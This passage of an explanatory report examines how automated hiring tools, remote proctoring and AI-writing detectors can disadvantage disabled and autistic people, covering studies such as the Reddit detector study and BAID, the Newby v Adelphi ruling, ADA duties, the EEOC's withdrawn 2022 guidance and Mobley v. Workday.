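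These tests are more relevant to some jobs than others. Reading a customer's mood is plausibly part of a sales job, so an employer could defend some test of it. But Aon presents ADEPT-15 as suitable for all roles at all levels, and the ACLU points out that Aon's package for drivers and machine operators includes it. It is hard to see why a lorry driver's liking for predictable days should count against him. The philosophers Wiggleton-Little and Callender take seriously the employers' case that personality scores predict performance and that employers have a right to consider personality, but they conclude that such screening probably harms neurodivergent applicants disproportionately.

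A test without social content seems to be much fairer to autistic people. *Examining the Use of Game-Based Assessments for Hiring Autistic Job Seekers* (Willis, Powell-Rudy and colleagues, 2021) compared 263 autistic job seekers with 323 general applicants for graduate jobs. On one pair of HireVue's games, which involved remembering numbers, adding them up and matching moving shapes, autistic applicants averaged 2.84 out of 5 and the others 2.81. On the other pair, which replaced the sums with recalling strings of digits and letters, autistic applicants averaged 2.53 and the others 2.65, a gap of 0.22 standard deviations.

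The lead researcher worked for HireVue, and the study was too small to detect small gaps reliably. Its results fit earlier research it cites, in which the gap between autistic and neurotypical people was 0.23 for working memory and 1.09 for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel. At the 30th-percentile cut-off above, an employer would reject about 38% of autistic applicants with a gap of 0.22, compared with 60% with the gap in reading faces.

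These results also weaken part of the ACLU's case against Aon, the part about a memory game called gridChallenge. The ACLU infers a risk for autistic people from research showing that they have weaker working memory on average, but if the gap is around 0.2 standard deviations, the risk is modest. The evidence on race is more direct, because Aon's own study found that Black test-takers averaged 0.48 standard deviations below white ones.

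### Scoring the applicant's own face, gaze and voice

Unlike Emotify, which tests how applicants judge someone else's face, other software analyses the applicant's own. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, such software usually takes in a video, measures features such as the position of the eyebrows and whether the mouth is open, and compares them with a large set of examples. An employer might then treat the result as a sign of enthusiasm or confidence.

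A person with facial paralysis may be unable to raise one eyebrow. Parkinson's disease can reduce facial movement, and cerebral palsy can cause involuntary movements. Software trained on few such faces may classify a keen applicant as bored.

The ACLU of Massachusetts, a campaign group, compares emotion recognition to the lie detector and argues that movements of the body and face don't reliably reveal what someone feels. EPIC had complained to the FTC about the vendor HireVue's analysis of applicants' faces, and in January 2021 HireVue announced that it would drop the analysis because it "wasn't worth the concern". Aon also decided not to score visual cues, because it considered the technology not advanced enough.

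Gaze is even more closely linked to diagnosis. Software in an American medical device diagnoses autism from children's eye movements as they watch videos of social scenes, according to a filing reproduced by Innolitics. The average difference between autistic and non-autistic people in eye-tracking studies is moderate, at 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Eye contact is also hard to measure in a webcam interview, because anyone who looks at the interviewer's face on the screen is looking away from the camera.

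Software that scores tone of voice would treat an even tone as a sign of low energy or lack of interest, although some autistic people speak that way when they are fascinated. Dysarthria changes pitch and loudness for physical reasons. An AAC user's tone comes mostly from the speech device, so the software would mostly be scoring the device's voice.

Software can also infer personality from words alone. Aon's video interview tool, vidAssess-AI, turns the applicant's speech into text, and a language model then marks phrases as positive or negative signs of the traits in ADEPT-15, Aon's personality test. An applicant with dysarthria could get a lower personality score because the software transcribed a word wrongly. The ACLU's *Model Card for gridChallenge Cognitive Assessment* (2024), published with similar summaries of Aon's other tools, reports finding no public validation study for vidAssess-AI.

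### Remote proctoring

Remote proctoring software watches applicants through their webcams and microphones to detect cheating. It typically flags applicants who look away from the screen, move out of the frame or make a noise, as well as any second voice or face. The reasoning is that an applicant who looks away may be reading notes, and a second voice may belong to someone giving answers.

AI evaluators can flag disabled people for many innocent reasons. Someone with Tourette's syndrome may jerk their head or make sounds. An applicant with ADHD may fidget or look at the ceiling while thinking, and one with dyslexia may read the question aloud. A blind applicant's screen reader adds a second voice to the audio, and a Deaf applicant's interpreter may add a second face to the video.

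Suppose 1,000 people take a test. Of these, 20 cheat, and another 30 are honest but have a condition that makes them look away or make noises. The software flags 16 of the cheats, 12 of the 30, and 38 of the other 950. Of the 66 people flagged, 50 are honest. People with such a condition make up about 3% of the honest test-takers but 24% of the honest people flagged. These rates are invented, but an employer should ask a vendor for the real ones.

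A flag does little harm if a person watches the clip and recognises a tic or a screen reader, but a lot if the employer rejects flagged applicants automatically or the reviewer doesn't know about the disability and sees only someone whose eyes keep leaving the screen. Employers could let applicants explain a flag before anyone acts on it, and switch off the sound alerts for someone who has arranged to use a screen reader.

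## AI-writing detectors and false accusations against neurodivergent writers

AI-writing detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Writing habits linked to a disability might cause a false positive, in which the detector flags a human's text as AI-written. A flagged student can receive a zero or a disciplinary record. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers used these tools regularly.

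### How a detector scores a text

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity combines those probabilities into one number:

Perplexity = (1 / (p1 × p2 × … × pN))^(1/N)

A text's perplexity is the Nth root of the reciprocal of the product of its word probabilities, where N is the number of words. If a language model gives the four words of "The results were clear" probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words at every step. If the last word were "patchy", with a probability of 1/64, the perplexity would be 8. Language models tend to write likely words, so detectors use low perplexity as a sign of AI writing.

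Some detectors also use burstiness, the variation between sentences. One way to calculate it is to divide the standard deviation of the sentence lengths by their average. Three sentences of 12 words each have a burstiness of zero, while sentences of 4, 12 and 20 words score much higher. AI text tends to vary less than human text.

Other detectors are classifiers trained on large numbers of human and AI texts to tell the two apart, and they may rely on patterns that nobody chose. GPTZero, a popular commercial detector, estimates the probability that a text is human, AI-written or a mixture, and picks the most likely label. Vendors usually set their detectors to avoid false positives, even though this means missing some AI text. Unlike a plagiarism checker, which can show the copied source, a detector gives a teacher nothing to check its result against.

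### Why a disabled writer's text might look machine-made

Careful, plain human writing can also have low perplexity. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran 91 essays by people taking TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, through seven detectors. According to Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of these essays as AI-written, but did far better on essays by American pupils. The usual explanation is that people writing in a second language use a narrower range of words and sentence patterns. Deaf people who write English as a second language could face the same problem.

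Detectors may also wrongly flag formal and formulaic writing. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites research in which literature reviews were particularly prone to false positives. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), GPTZero's scores rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary. The correlations were modest, at about 0.3, and may arise because AI text contains more of those words. Still, an autistic student who writes formally, or who follows an essay template from a support tutor, could produce text with these features.

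Assistive tools might add to the risk of a false accusation. An AAC user who accepts a predictive keyboard's suggestions chooses words that a language model rates as likely, which is roughly what low perplexity means. Spellcheckers remove misspellings that would make a dyslexic student's text less predictable. Dictation software often drops false starts and repeated words. These are inferences from how detectors work and would need testing on real essays.

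GPTZero's "AI written" label includes human text that AI has rewritten, so a dyslexic student who lets a grammar tool rewrite whole sentences might get a flag that is correct by GPTZero's definition, even though the argument is entirely hers. Whether she has cheated depends on the rules of the course. Detectors can also overstate light AI use. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test in which the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan put 81 essays through Turnitin, the detector that many universities use. When AI had written 15% to 40% of the words, Turnitin often reported a higher share.

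### Autistic writers on Reddit

Autistic students and academics have said for several years that people and detectors mistake their writing for AI. Chambers and Kelley tested this claim in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. They collected 59,947 Reddit posts, each by a different person and at least 1,000 characters long. Some came from 13 forums for autistic people, and the rest from 12 general forums where people write similar long, personal posts.

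The researchers couldn't check anyone's diagnosis, so they called the groups "likely-autistic" and "general-Reddit". They removed general posts that mentioned autism or whose writers also appeared in the autism forums. They tried to remove posts by people writing about an autistic relative. They ran the remaining posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to identify text from GPT-2, an early language model.

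| Test | Posts | Likely-autistic posts flagged | General posts flagged | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original length | 59,947 | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.25 |
| Cut to 300 words | 33,216 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.50 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a flag in the two groups after adjusting for the other features the researchers measured, such as perplexity and post date. They ran the second test because the general posts were longer on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often. In that test, the detector flagged about five more posts per thousand from the autism forums than from the general ones. Both gaps are statistically significant.

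The results did not support the explanation that autistic writing is more predictable. Perplexity and burstiness were similar in both groups, though slightly higher in the likely-autistic posts. Posts with low perplexity were more likely to be flagged in the first test, but perplexity had no significant effect in the second. Burstiness, word length and sentence length had no significant effect in either test. Clinical manuals describe autistic language as formal and repetitive, but other research describes it as full of unusual phrases and invented words, which should raise perplexity.

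The study is weak evidence about the detectors that universities use now. It tested a detector that OpenAI built for a model that is now seven years old, and it used Reddit posts, which are not much like student essays. Chambers and Kelley briefly tried a second free detector, but its scores matched the first's to two decimal places, so it was probably the same software under another name. The forums also differed in subject, and a detector that reacted to words about diagnosis or therapy could produce the same gap.

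The researchers suspect that the true gap is larger, because the general group will include some autistic people who did not say they were autistic. This reasoning holds if writing style causes the gap, but not if subject matter does. Chambers told Newsday, a New York newspaper, that the question needs more study.

### School essays by disability status

Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), who work for Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, tested four freely available detectors in *BAID* on essays that pupils wrote for standardised tests. They had better information about their writers, because the collection records whether each pupil has a disability. The comparison covered about 7,400 essays. The table shows the share of human essays that each detector failed to recognise as human.

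| Detector | Pupils with a disability | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 19% | 16% |
| E5-small | 81% | 63% |
| Radar | 35% | 34% |
| ZipPy | 74% | 85% |

E5-small wrongly flagged disabled pupils' essays as AI-written much more often than other pupils' essays. ZipPy wrongly flagged other pupils more often, and the remaining two detectors showed little difference. The essay collection doesn't separate types of disability, so it groups pupils with dyslexia with those who use wheelchairs. Desklib showed a wider gap for pupils still learning English, wrongly flagging 23% of their essays against 15% of other pupils'. Even Desklib misclassified about one human-written essay in six, so no school should use any of the four detectors at these settings, whether or not they show a gap between groups.

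### Tests that found few or no false positives

Commercial detectors have done much better in recent tests. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used GPTZero on 7,462 applications, each with five essays, to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT one day before the 2022 deadline, so applicants in the first three years almost certainly wrote their essays without it. GPTZero flagged virtually none of those essays, and it was no more likely to wrongly flag international applicants than other applicants.

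The researchers counted only essays that GPTZero labelled "AI written" with high confidence. A teacher who also acts on "mixed" labels could accuse more innocent people.

Other tests also found no false positives. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), GPTZero and its competitor Pangram correctly classified all 200 human texts in a sample from a public benchmark. A study cited by Do found none in 160 student assignments, and Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays in Atamhenwan's test. But tests this small can't rule out a low error rate. A detector that correctly classifies 200 human texts could still have a false-positive rate of about 1.5%.

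These results are far below the 61% that Liang and colleagues found. Detectors have probably improved since 2023, and applicants to a competitive master's programme may write more fluent English than most TOEFL candidates. Text length could also matter, since Turnitin said in 2023 that its detector treated native and non-native writers significantly differently only on texts under 300 words.

None of these tests reports results for disabled writers. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes Turnitin's vice president for AI as saying that the company deliberately includes extra writing from underrepresented groups. But it does not train its detector specifically on neurodivergent students' work, and it has no medical histories to check for a gap. A low overall false-positive rate could therefore hide a much higher rate for a small group. If autistic students wrote 3% of the human essays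 and the detector flagged 5% of theirs and 0.8% of everyone else's, the overall rate would be under 1%.

Turnitin says that it keeps its false-positive rate for whole documents below 1% and does not report scores under 20%, accepting that it will miss some AI writing. Chechitelli, the company's chief product officer, puts the error rate for single sentences at around 4%. In an early post, *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, Chechitelli tells teachers to plan for mistakes and give students the benefit of the doubt. In Turnitin's view, a score should start a conversation with the student, and the teacher has to decide what happened.

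### How often a flag is wrong

As with proctoring software, even a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations when most people are honest. Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay, AI wrote 100 of the essays, and a detector catches 80 of those. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 human essays. Of the 89 students it flags, 9, or about one in ten, are innocent.

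| AI-written essays in 1,000 | False-positive rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 100 | 2% | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| 20 | 1% | 16 | About 10 | 38% |
| 200 | 1% | 160 | 8 | 5% |

The first two rows could also describe two groups of students at the same university. If the detector wrongly flags autistic students twice as often as others, a flag against an autistic student is nearly twice as likely to be wrong, but the professor sees the same score for both groups. If the false positive rates were 1.2% and 1.7%, as in the second Reddit test, 12% and 16% of the flags would be wrong, respectively.

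The last two rows show that a flag is more likely to be correct when more students use AI. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports that 19.4% of the student work Turnitin checked at American institutions scored above 80%. That figure comes from the detector itself, but if it is roughly right, a flag on an American campus is now fairly reliable. Many innocent students can still be flagged. Do describes how Vanderbilt University switched the detector off after calculating that a 1% error rate on the 75,000 papers it checked in a year would mean about 750 false flags. Waterloo, Curtin, UCLA and UC San Diego have also dropped Turnitin's AI detection.

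The risk also builds up over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays, and every essay carries the same independent risk, a student who writes 40 has about a one in three chance of at least one false flag. The risk probably isn't independent, because a student with an unusual style writes that way in every essay. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, describes a case that the ombudsman for universities in England and Wales published in July 2025. A university accused and penalised an autistic student, then cleared them on review. The same software had already flagged an earlier piece of the student's work, which the university had also found to be human-written.

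### Newby v Adelphi University

Orion Newby's lawsuit against Adelphi University in New York shows how a flag can turn into a disciplinary finding. Newby started his degree in August 2024, according to Judge Randy Sue Marber's decision in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026). He has Level 2 autism, the middle of the three levels clinicians use, and joined Bridges, Adelphi's support programme for autistic students and others with related conditions.

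That November, he submitted a history essay after getting help from a Bridges tutor. His professor, who knew he was in the programme, gave it zero and reported him for using AI. Turnitin had scored the essay at 100%, which is an estimate of how much of the text AI wrote, not a measure of confidence. Newby denied using AI. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and both gave it 0%.

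According to Newsday, the professor told the court that he had not treated the score as conclusive. He said he also suspected the essay because it was too advanced for a first-year student, left out required details and cited works he hadn't assigned. He added that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, which Newby disputed. Newby's mother said the family went through his essays with tutors sentence by sentence, which might explain why one seemed too advanced for a first-year student.

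On 3 December, Adelphi's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day, the professor emailed Newby to say he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, and suggested that Newby write back saying AI had not written the essay. Newby appealed. The officer rejected the appeal two days later, saying a group of faculty had found the evidence sufficient.

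New York courts give private universities a lot of freedom over discipline, so Marber could consider only whether Adelphi had acted without a rational basis or had failed to follow its own rules. On 28 January 2026, Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. The professor's email had undermined the accusation behind the finding. Adelphi had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, although its code of conduct promises this, and the officer had not considered the results from the other two detectors. The same officer had issued the finding and ruled on the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

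Marber did not decide whether Newby used AI, whether Turnitin is accurate, or whether Adelphi broke disability law. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* says the court found that he did not use AI, but the decision does not go that far. The judge objected that Adelphi had ignored the two 0% scores but did not say the scores were right. The judge also did not rule on the lawsuit's argument that Adelphi failed to consider how Newby's disabilities might affect the "voice" of the essay. A university that relied on the same Turnitin score but gave the student a proper hearing might well win.

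### Accusations without a detector

Banning detectors would not end these accusations, because people also guess whether a text is AI-written. Isley and colleagues gave five admissions officers a set of applicants' essays, about half of them written by AI, and asked them to judge which were which. GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays that the officers suspected were AI-written. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even when the analysis controlled for writing quality. Whether AI had written the essay made no significant difference to the marks. An applicant whose natural style sounds like a chatbot's could therefore lose marks without being accused of using AI.

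In a lawsuit against the University of Michigan, a student known as Jane Doe alleges that an instructor mistook traits of her disabilities for AI use. She has anxiety and obsessive compulsive disorder, which she says contribute to her formal tone, meticulous structure and consistent style. According to GovTech's *Student Sues University of Michigan Over AI Misconduct Accusation*, she alleges that the instructor relied on his own judgement of her style and on a comparison between her essay and text that an AI produced from her outline and his feedback. He allegedly treated the similarity as proof. If so, the test was a poor one, because two essays based on the same outline will probably resemble each other whoever writes them.

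Newby won on rationality and procedure, but Doe is suing for disability discrimination. El-Yaouti (2026), in *University of Michigan Student Sues, Claims AI Accusations Stemmed From Disability*, reports that Doe's claims rest on the ADA and the Rehabilitation Act, which bars disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The university said it doesn't comment on pending litigation.

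## What the ADA requires, and the EEOC guidance removed in 2025

Doe's lawsuit against the University of Michigan relies on the ADA, which Congress passed in 1990. Separate parts of the Act cover universities, businesses and local services. Title I governs hiring and applies to employment agencies, unions and employers with at least 15 workers.

Title I protects people who can do the essential tasks of a job, with a reasonable accommodation if they need one. Someone has a disability under the Act if an impairment substantially limits a major life activity, such as speaking, communicating or concentrating. In *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022), the EEOC explained that a condition need not be severe or permanent, and can qualify if it makes an activity slower or more difficult than it is for most people. The tax preparer's stutter would almost certainly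 qualify.

The ADA lists practices that count as discrimination in 42 U.S.C. § 12112, and the EEOC's regulations in 29 C.F.R. part 1630 give more detail. Four duties matter most for automated interviews, and the tax preparer's interview shows how each would apply.

### Accommodating the applicant

An employer must make reasonable accommodations for a disability it knows about, unless that would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. The tax preparer could ask for more time, for software that waits longer before it stops listening, or for a person to mark his recording.

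According to the EEOC, he would only have to tell the firm that a medical condition may make the test difficult or lower the result. He would not have to mention the ADA. The firm may ask for medical evidence if the disability isn't obvious, but it must respond promptly and keep that evidence out of his personnel file. If he tells only the software vendor and the vendor does nothing, the firm is probably still responsible.

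This duty usually depends on a request. In the invented case he never made one, perhaps because nobody told him that software would mark his answers for clarity and concision, and the firm could reasonably reply that it received no request. In the D.K. complaint, the applicant says she asked for captioning, and the dispute is about what Intuit provided.

The duty never requires an employer to lower its performance standards. The tax preparer is entitled to another way of showing that he knows the two-year rule, but the firm can still expect him to know it.

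### Criteria that screen people out

An employer also may not use tests or criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out an individual with a disability" unless they are job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity (ADA text on govinfo). This duty applies even when an applicant does not know to ask for an accommodation.

The tax preparer would first have to show that the scoring lowered his chances because of his stutter. The firm would then have to justify the criterion as it applied it. A rubric criterion for concision might be fair for a job that involves clients, but the firm would have to defend deducting points for repeated sounds. To use the defence in section 12113, it would also have to show that he could not meet the standard even with a reasonable accommodation.

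He would also need to show that the lost points led to the lost interview. If the lowest-scoring applicant to get an interview scored 15, even a perfect transcript would leave him short, so he would have to challenge the marks for clarity and concision too.

### Tests that measure the skill

The third duty is the legal counterpart of removing construct-irrelevant factors. When an applicant has a disability that impairs "sensory, manual, or speaking skills", the employer must choose and run its tests so that the results accurately reflect the ability they are supposed to measure. Tests meant to measure the impaired skills themselves are exempt.

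On the invented facts, this is the tax preparer's best argument. The question was presented as a test of tax knowledge, and he answered it correctly, but he lost four points because the software transcribed "exclude" as "conclude". The firm can't easily rely on the exception for those points, since the question wasn't presented as a test of whether a machine could understand him.

The firm has a better answer on clarity if it says the interview also tested spoken communication. The argument would then return to whether the job needs that kind of speaking, as an air traffic controller's does.

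The wording on impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills covers a stutter, dysarthria, deafness and blindness. It fits autism, ADHD and depression less well, because they may lower a score without impairing any of those skills. An autistic applicant who lost points for an even tone of voice would probably rely on the rule against tests that screen out people with disabilities.

### Medical questions before an offer

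Before offering someone a job, an employer may not carry out a medical examination or ask whether the applicant has a disability. It may ask whether they can do the work and ask for evidence to support an accommodation request.

An interviewer, human or automated, therefore could not ask the tax preparer whether he has a speech disorder. Software that labelled his voice "possible stutter", or estimated his risk of depression from it, would probably also break the rule. The EEOC's view was that a tool capable of identifying medical conditions is unlawful at this stage. Software that only took points off for hesitation probably would not break the rule, although it could still screen him out. The rule protects all applicants, with or without a disability.

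The best-known case on personality tests is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center*, which the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit decided in 2005. Rent-A-Center made employees who wanted promotion answer questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which psychologists use to help diagnose mental illness. The company said it used the answers only to assess personality traits. The court held that the test was still a medical examination, because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and it hurt the job prospects of people with a mental illness.

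*Karraker* helps applicants most when an employer uses an actual clinical test. The ACLU says the commercial products Emotify and ADEPT-15 closely resemble clinical tests, but a court would have to decide whether they are similar enough to count as medical examinations. The EEOC gave an example that helps the vendors. It said a personality test may ask whether friends describe the applicant as "generally optimistic", even though the answer may have some connection with depression. But if an applicant with major depression answers no and loses the job because of it, the test may have screened them out.

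### The EEOC's 2022 guidance

The EEOC issued its guidance on 12 May 2022 as technical assistance, which explains the law without adding to it. It described three common ways in which an employer's software could violate the ADA:

- The employer fails to provide an accommodation that the applicant needs for the software to rate them fairly.
- The software screens out someone who could do the job with a reasonable accommodation, whether or not anyone intended it.
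- The software asks about disability, or amounts to a medical examination, before a job offer.

One of the EEOC's examples, very close to the tax preparer's case, was video interviewing software that analyses speech patterns to judge how well applicants solve problems. The EEOC said the software was unlikely to score someone fairly if a speech impediment made their speech patterns significantly different. If the employer rejected them because of the score, the speech impediment might in effect have screened them out.

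The EEOC also addressed vendors' common claim that a tool is "bias-free", which usually means that the vendor has compared average results by race or sex and adjusted the tool to reduce any gaps. The EEOC warned that these steps do not show that a tool avoids disability discrimination. Comparing the average results of disabled and other applicants would not show this either, because a disability may lower one applicant's score even if other disabled people do well.

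The other assurance is that a tool is "validated", meaning there is evidence that it measures or predicts something important for the job. The EEOC gave the example of an employer that requires a 90% score on a video-game memory test. The test may measure memory accurately for most people, but a blind applicant with an excellent memory can't play the game.

A prediction can also be wrong because it assumes ordinary working conditions. In another of the EEOC's examples, a test correctly shows that someone with post-traumatic stress disorder would struggle to ignore distractions in a typical office. The result is weak evidence of how they would perform with a quiet desk or noise-cancelling headphones, which the employer may have to provide.

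The EEOC's "promising practices" were suggestions for avoiding these problems. Most of them would have helped the tax preparer.

| Suggested practice | What the firm could have done |
|---|---|
| Tell applicants what the tool measures, how it does so, and which disabilities might lower the result | Warn him that software would transcribe his answers and mark them for clarity and concision, and that a stutter might affect both |
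| Explain how to request an accommodation, and consider requests made after a poor result | Let him ask for a person to mark his recording, even after the rejection email |
| Measure necessary abilities directly | Mark what he knows about tax, and leave out features of speech that are only loosely linked to good advice |
| Ask the vendor whether it designed the tool with disabled people in mind | Find out whether the vendor had tested it with people who stutter |
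| Make sure the vendor passes on requests for accommodation | Respond to a message that he sent to the vendor's help desk |

The first suggestion is the most valuable, because applicants can't ask for help with a problem they don't know about. It is also difficult to follow, because a firm can't warn applicants that a stutter may lower their scores unless somebody has checked, and few studies have measured how LLMs score disabled people's answers.

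### The Justice Department's version

The Justice Department enforces the employment rules against state and local governments, while the EEOC deals with private employers and the federal government. The department published *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* on the same day the EEOC published its guidance. The department's document is shorter and gives the same account of the law.

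Its examples come from public employers. A county that uses facial and voice analysis to judge applicants' skills may screen out qualified people with autism or speech impairments. A transport agency that makes its software work for blind applicants may still violate the ADA if the software disadvantages applicants with autism or epilepsy.

The Justice Department also warned about tools that compare applicants with an employer's successful staff. Employers have historically kept disabled people out of many jobs, so few of those staff may be disabled. An interview scorer trained on recordings of a firm's best tax preparers might have had no example of a good answer from someone who stutters.

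The department advised employers to examine hiring technology before they use it, and regularly afterwards. Regular checks matter for agentic assessors because a vendor can replace the underlying model without changing anything the employer sees.

### What the EEOC removed

In January 2025, the EEOC took its AI guidance off its website. National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that on 21 March 2026 the pages for the EEOC's AI initiative, the ADA document and a tip sheet for workers all returned errors. The page "Artificial Intelligence and the ADA" was still up but held little more than a video and broken links. The EEOC had also removed a document on AI and Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

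National Law Review suggests that the EEOC removed the guidance as part of a general withdrawal of Biden-era policies, not because its view of AI in hiring had changed. The Justice Department's document was still on ada.gov in July 2026 and still referred readers to the EEOC guidance. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, hosts the full text of the EEOC guidance.

The removal did not change what employers have to do. The EEOC had stated in the document that the guidance did not have the force of law and was not new policy. Employers' duties come from section 12112, which only Congress can repeal, and from regulations that the EEOC can't cancel by removing guidance from its website.

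Removing the guidance still left applicants worse off. Human resources managers no longer have an official explanation to consult on whether an interview scorer is lawful. The guidance might also have helped applicants in court, where judges can give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive. In a March 2026 ruling on the federal age discrimination law, a judge gave such weight to a long-standing EEOC interpretation, according to HR Dive (2026). If an applicant now cites the speech-impediment example, the employer will probably reply that the EEOC has withdrawn it.

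The effect on enforcement is harder to judge because there was little enforcement to begin with. Seyfarth reports that the EEOC had not brought a lawsuit of its own over an employer's use of AI even before its policy on disparate impact changed in April 2025. In March 2026, the agency's enforcement plan for 2024 to 2028 still listed hiring algorithms as a priority, but the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, had not listed AI among her stated priorities. The law firm Jackson Lewis has since referred readers to a new national enforcement plan, so the older plan may no longer be a good guide.

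### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and other agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact claims (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). These claims do not depend on the employer's intent. The order governs how agencies use their time and money, but it can't repeal a statute and doesn't stop applicants from suing.

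On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the government on the law, told the EEOC that its Title VII guidelines were unconstitutional. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the office argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start making decisions by race to even out the numbers, and that the Constitution forbids the government to push them into it. It concluded that disparate-impact law should apply only to practices that suggest intentional discrimination.

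The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion covers only Title VII and does not mention the ADA. A footnote excludes the age discrimination law because age is not a "suspect class", meaning a category that courts scrutinise most strictly when governments use it. The Supreme Court has not treated disability as a suspect class either, so the same reasoning would seem to exclude the ADA. An employer who gives a stammering applicant more time is also doing what the ADA explicitly requires, which makes a comparison with racial quotas hard to defend.

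The opinion could still influence disability cases, because Title VII and the ADA both use the phrases "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The Office of Legal Counsel reads these phrases very favourably to employers and would presume that aptitude tests are job-related. A firm defending an interview scorer could ask a court to read the ADA the same way, though the rest of the ADA's wording makes that argument harder.

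| Question | Title VII, as the Office of Legal Counsel reads it | The ADA's rule on screening out |
|---|---|---|
| What must the applicant show? | A specific practice caused a gap between groups | The criterion screens out, or tends to screen out, one disabled person or a class of them |
| What must the employer show? | The practice rationally serves a valid business purpose | The criterion is job-related and consistent with business necessity |
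| Who has to deal with the alternatives? | The applicant must prove that another practice would work just as well and exclude fewer people | The employer must show that no reasonable accommodation would let the applicant meet the standard |

Courts don't have to follow the opinion. *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*, a note from the American law firm AGG, points out that the opinion changes neither the statute nor existing case law, and that private disparate-impact claims remain available unless courts rule otherwise.

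The order has more practical effect on the ADA than the opinion does, through the EEOC's policy of closing charges that rest only on disparate impact. Charges about refused accommodations or medical questions are not disparate-impact charges, but a screen-out charge might be classed as one. The tax preparer could present his as an individual claim, since the statute covers a criterion that excludes "an individual", and he would not need statistics about other people who stutter. But judges and lawyers often call such claims disparate impact, and an EEOC investigator might do the same. If the agency closed his charge, he could normally still sue, at his own expense.

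Before suing, an applicant generally has to file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days of the alleged discrimination, or within 300 days if a state or local law also covers it.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

With federal agencies pulling back, the most important American case on hiring software is a private lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers in February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and been rejected every time.

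His disability claim was originally about the Workday-branded assessments or personality tests that some employers asked applicants to take. He alleges that people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on them.

#### Whether a vendor can be liable

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Workday argued that it only sells software and is not an employer under these laws. On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court for Northern California ruled that the case could go ahead. The ADA defines "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers give it a job they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

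Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor designed its software to reject everyone who had attended a historically Black college, without the knowledge of the employers who bought it. If vendors could not be agents, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She also saw no reason in the statutes to treat software differently from a person sorting CVs in an office.

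The ruling doesn't make every software company an agent. An employer might use a spreadsheet to filter out older applicants and email to send rejections, but the makers of those programs have no part in choosing whom to reject. By this reasoning, a company that only hosts recorded interviews is probably not an agent. One whose agentic assessor asks the questions, scores the answers and sends the rejections looks very much like one. A vendor that only recommends candidates is a less clear case, although Lin counted recommending whom to advance as part of the hiring function.

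Lin allowed the disparate impact claims based on race, age and disability to continue. At this stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, and she found it plausible that software explained more than 100 rejections across many industries. One rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday intended its tools to discriminate.

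The rejections are weak evidence of disability discrimination specifically, because strong competition or software that disfavoured older applicants could produce the same record. Mobley will need to show how the tests affected people with depression and anxiety.

In May 2025, Lin let the case proceed on behalf of a nationwide group, but only on the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance it later deleted.

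#### Gaps in employment as a sign of illness

Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, has survived cancer and has asthma. On 6 March 2026, Lin dismissed her disability claim because the complaint did not explain how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities, but allowed her to amend it.

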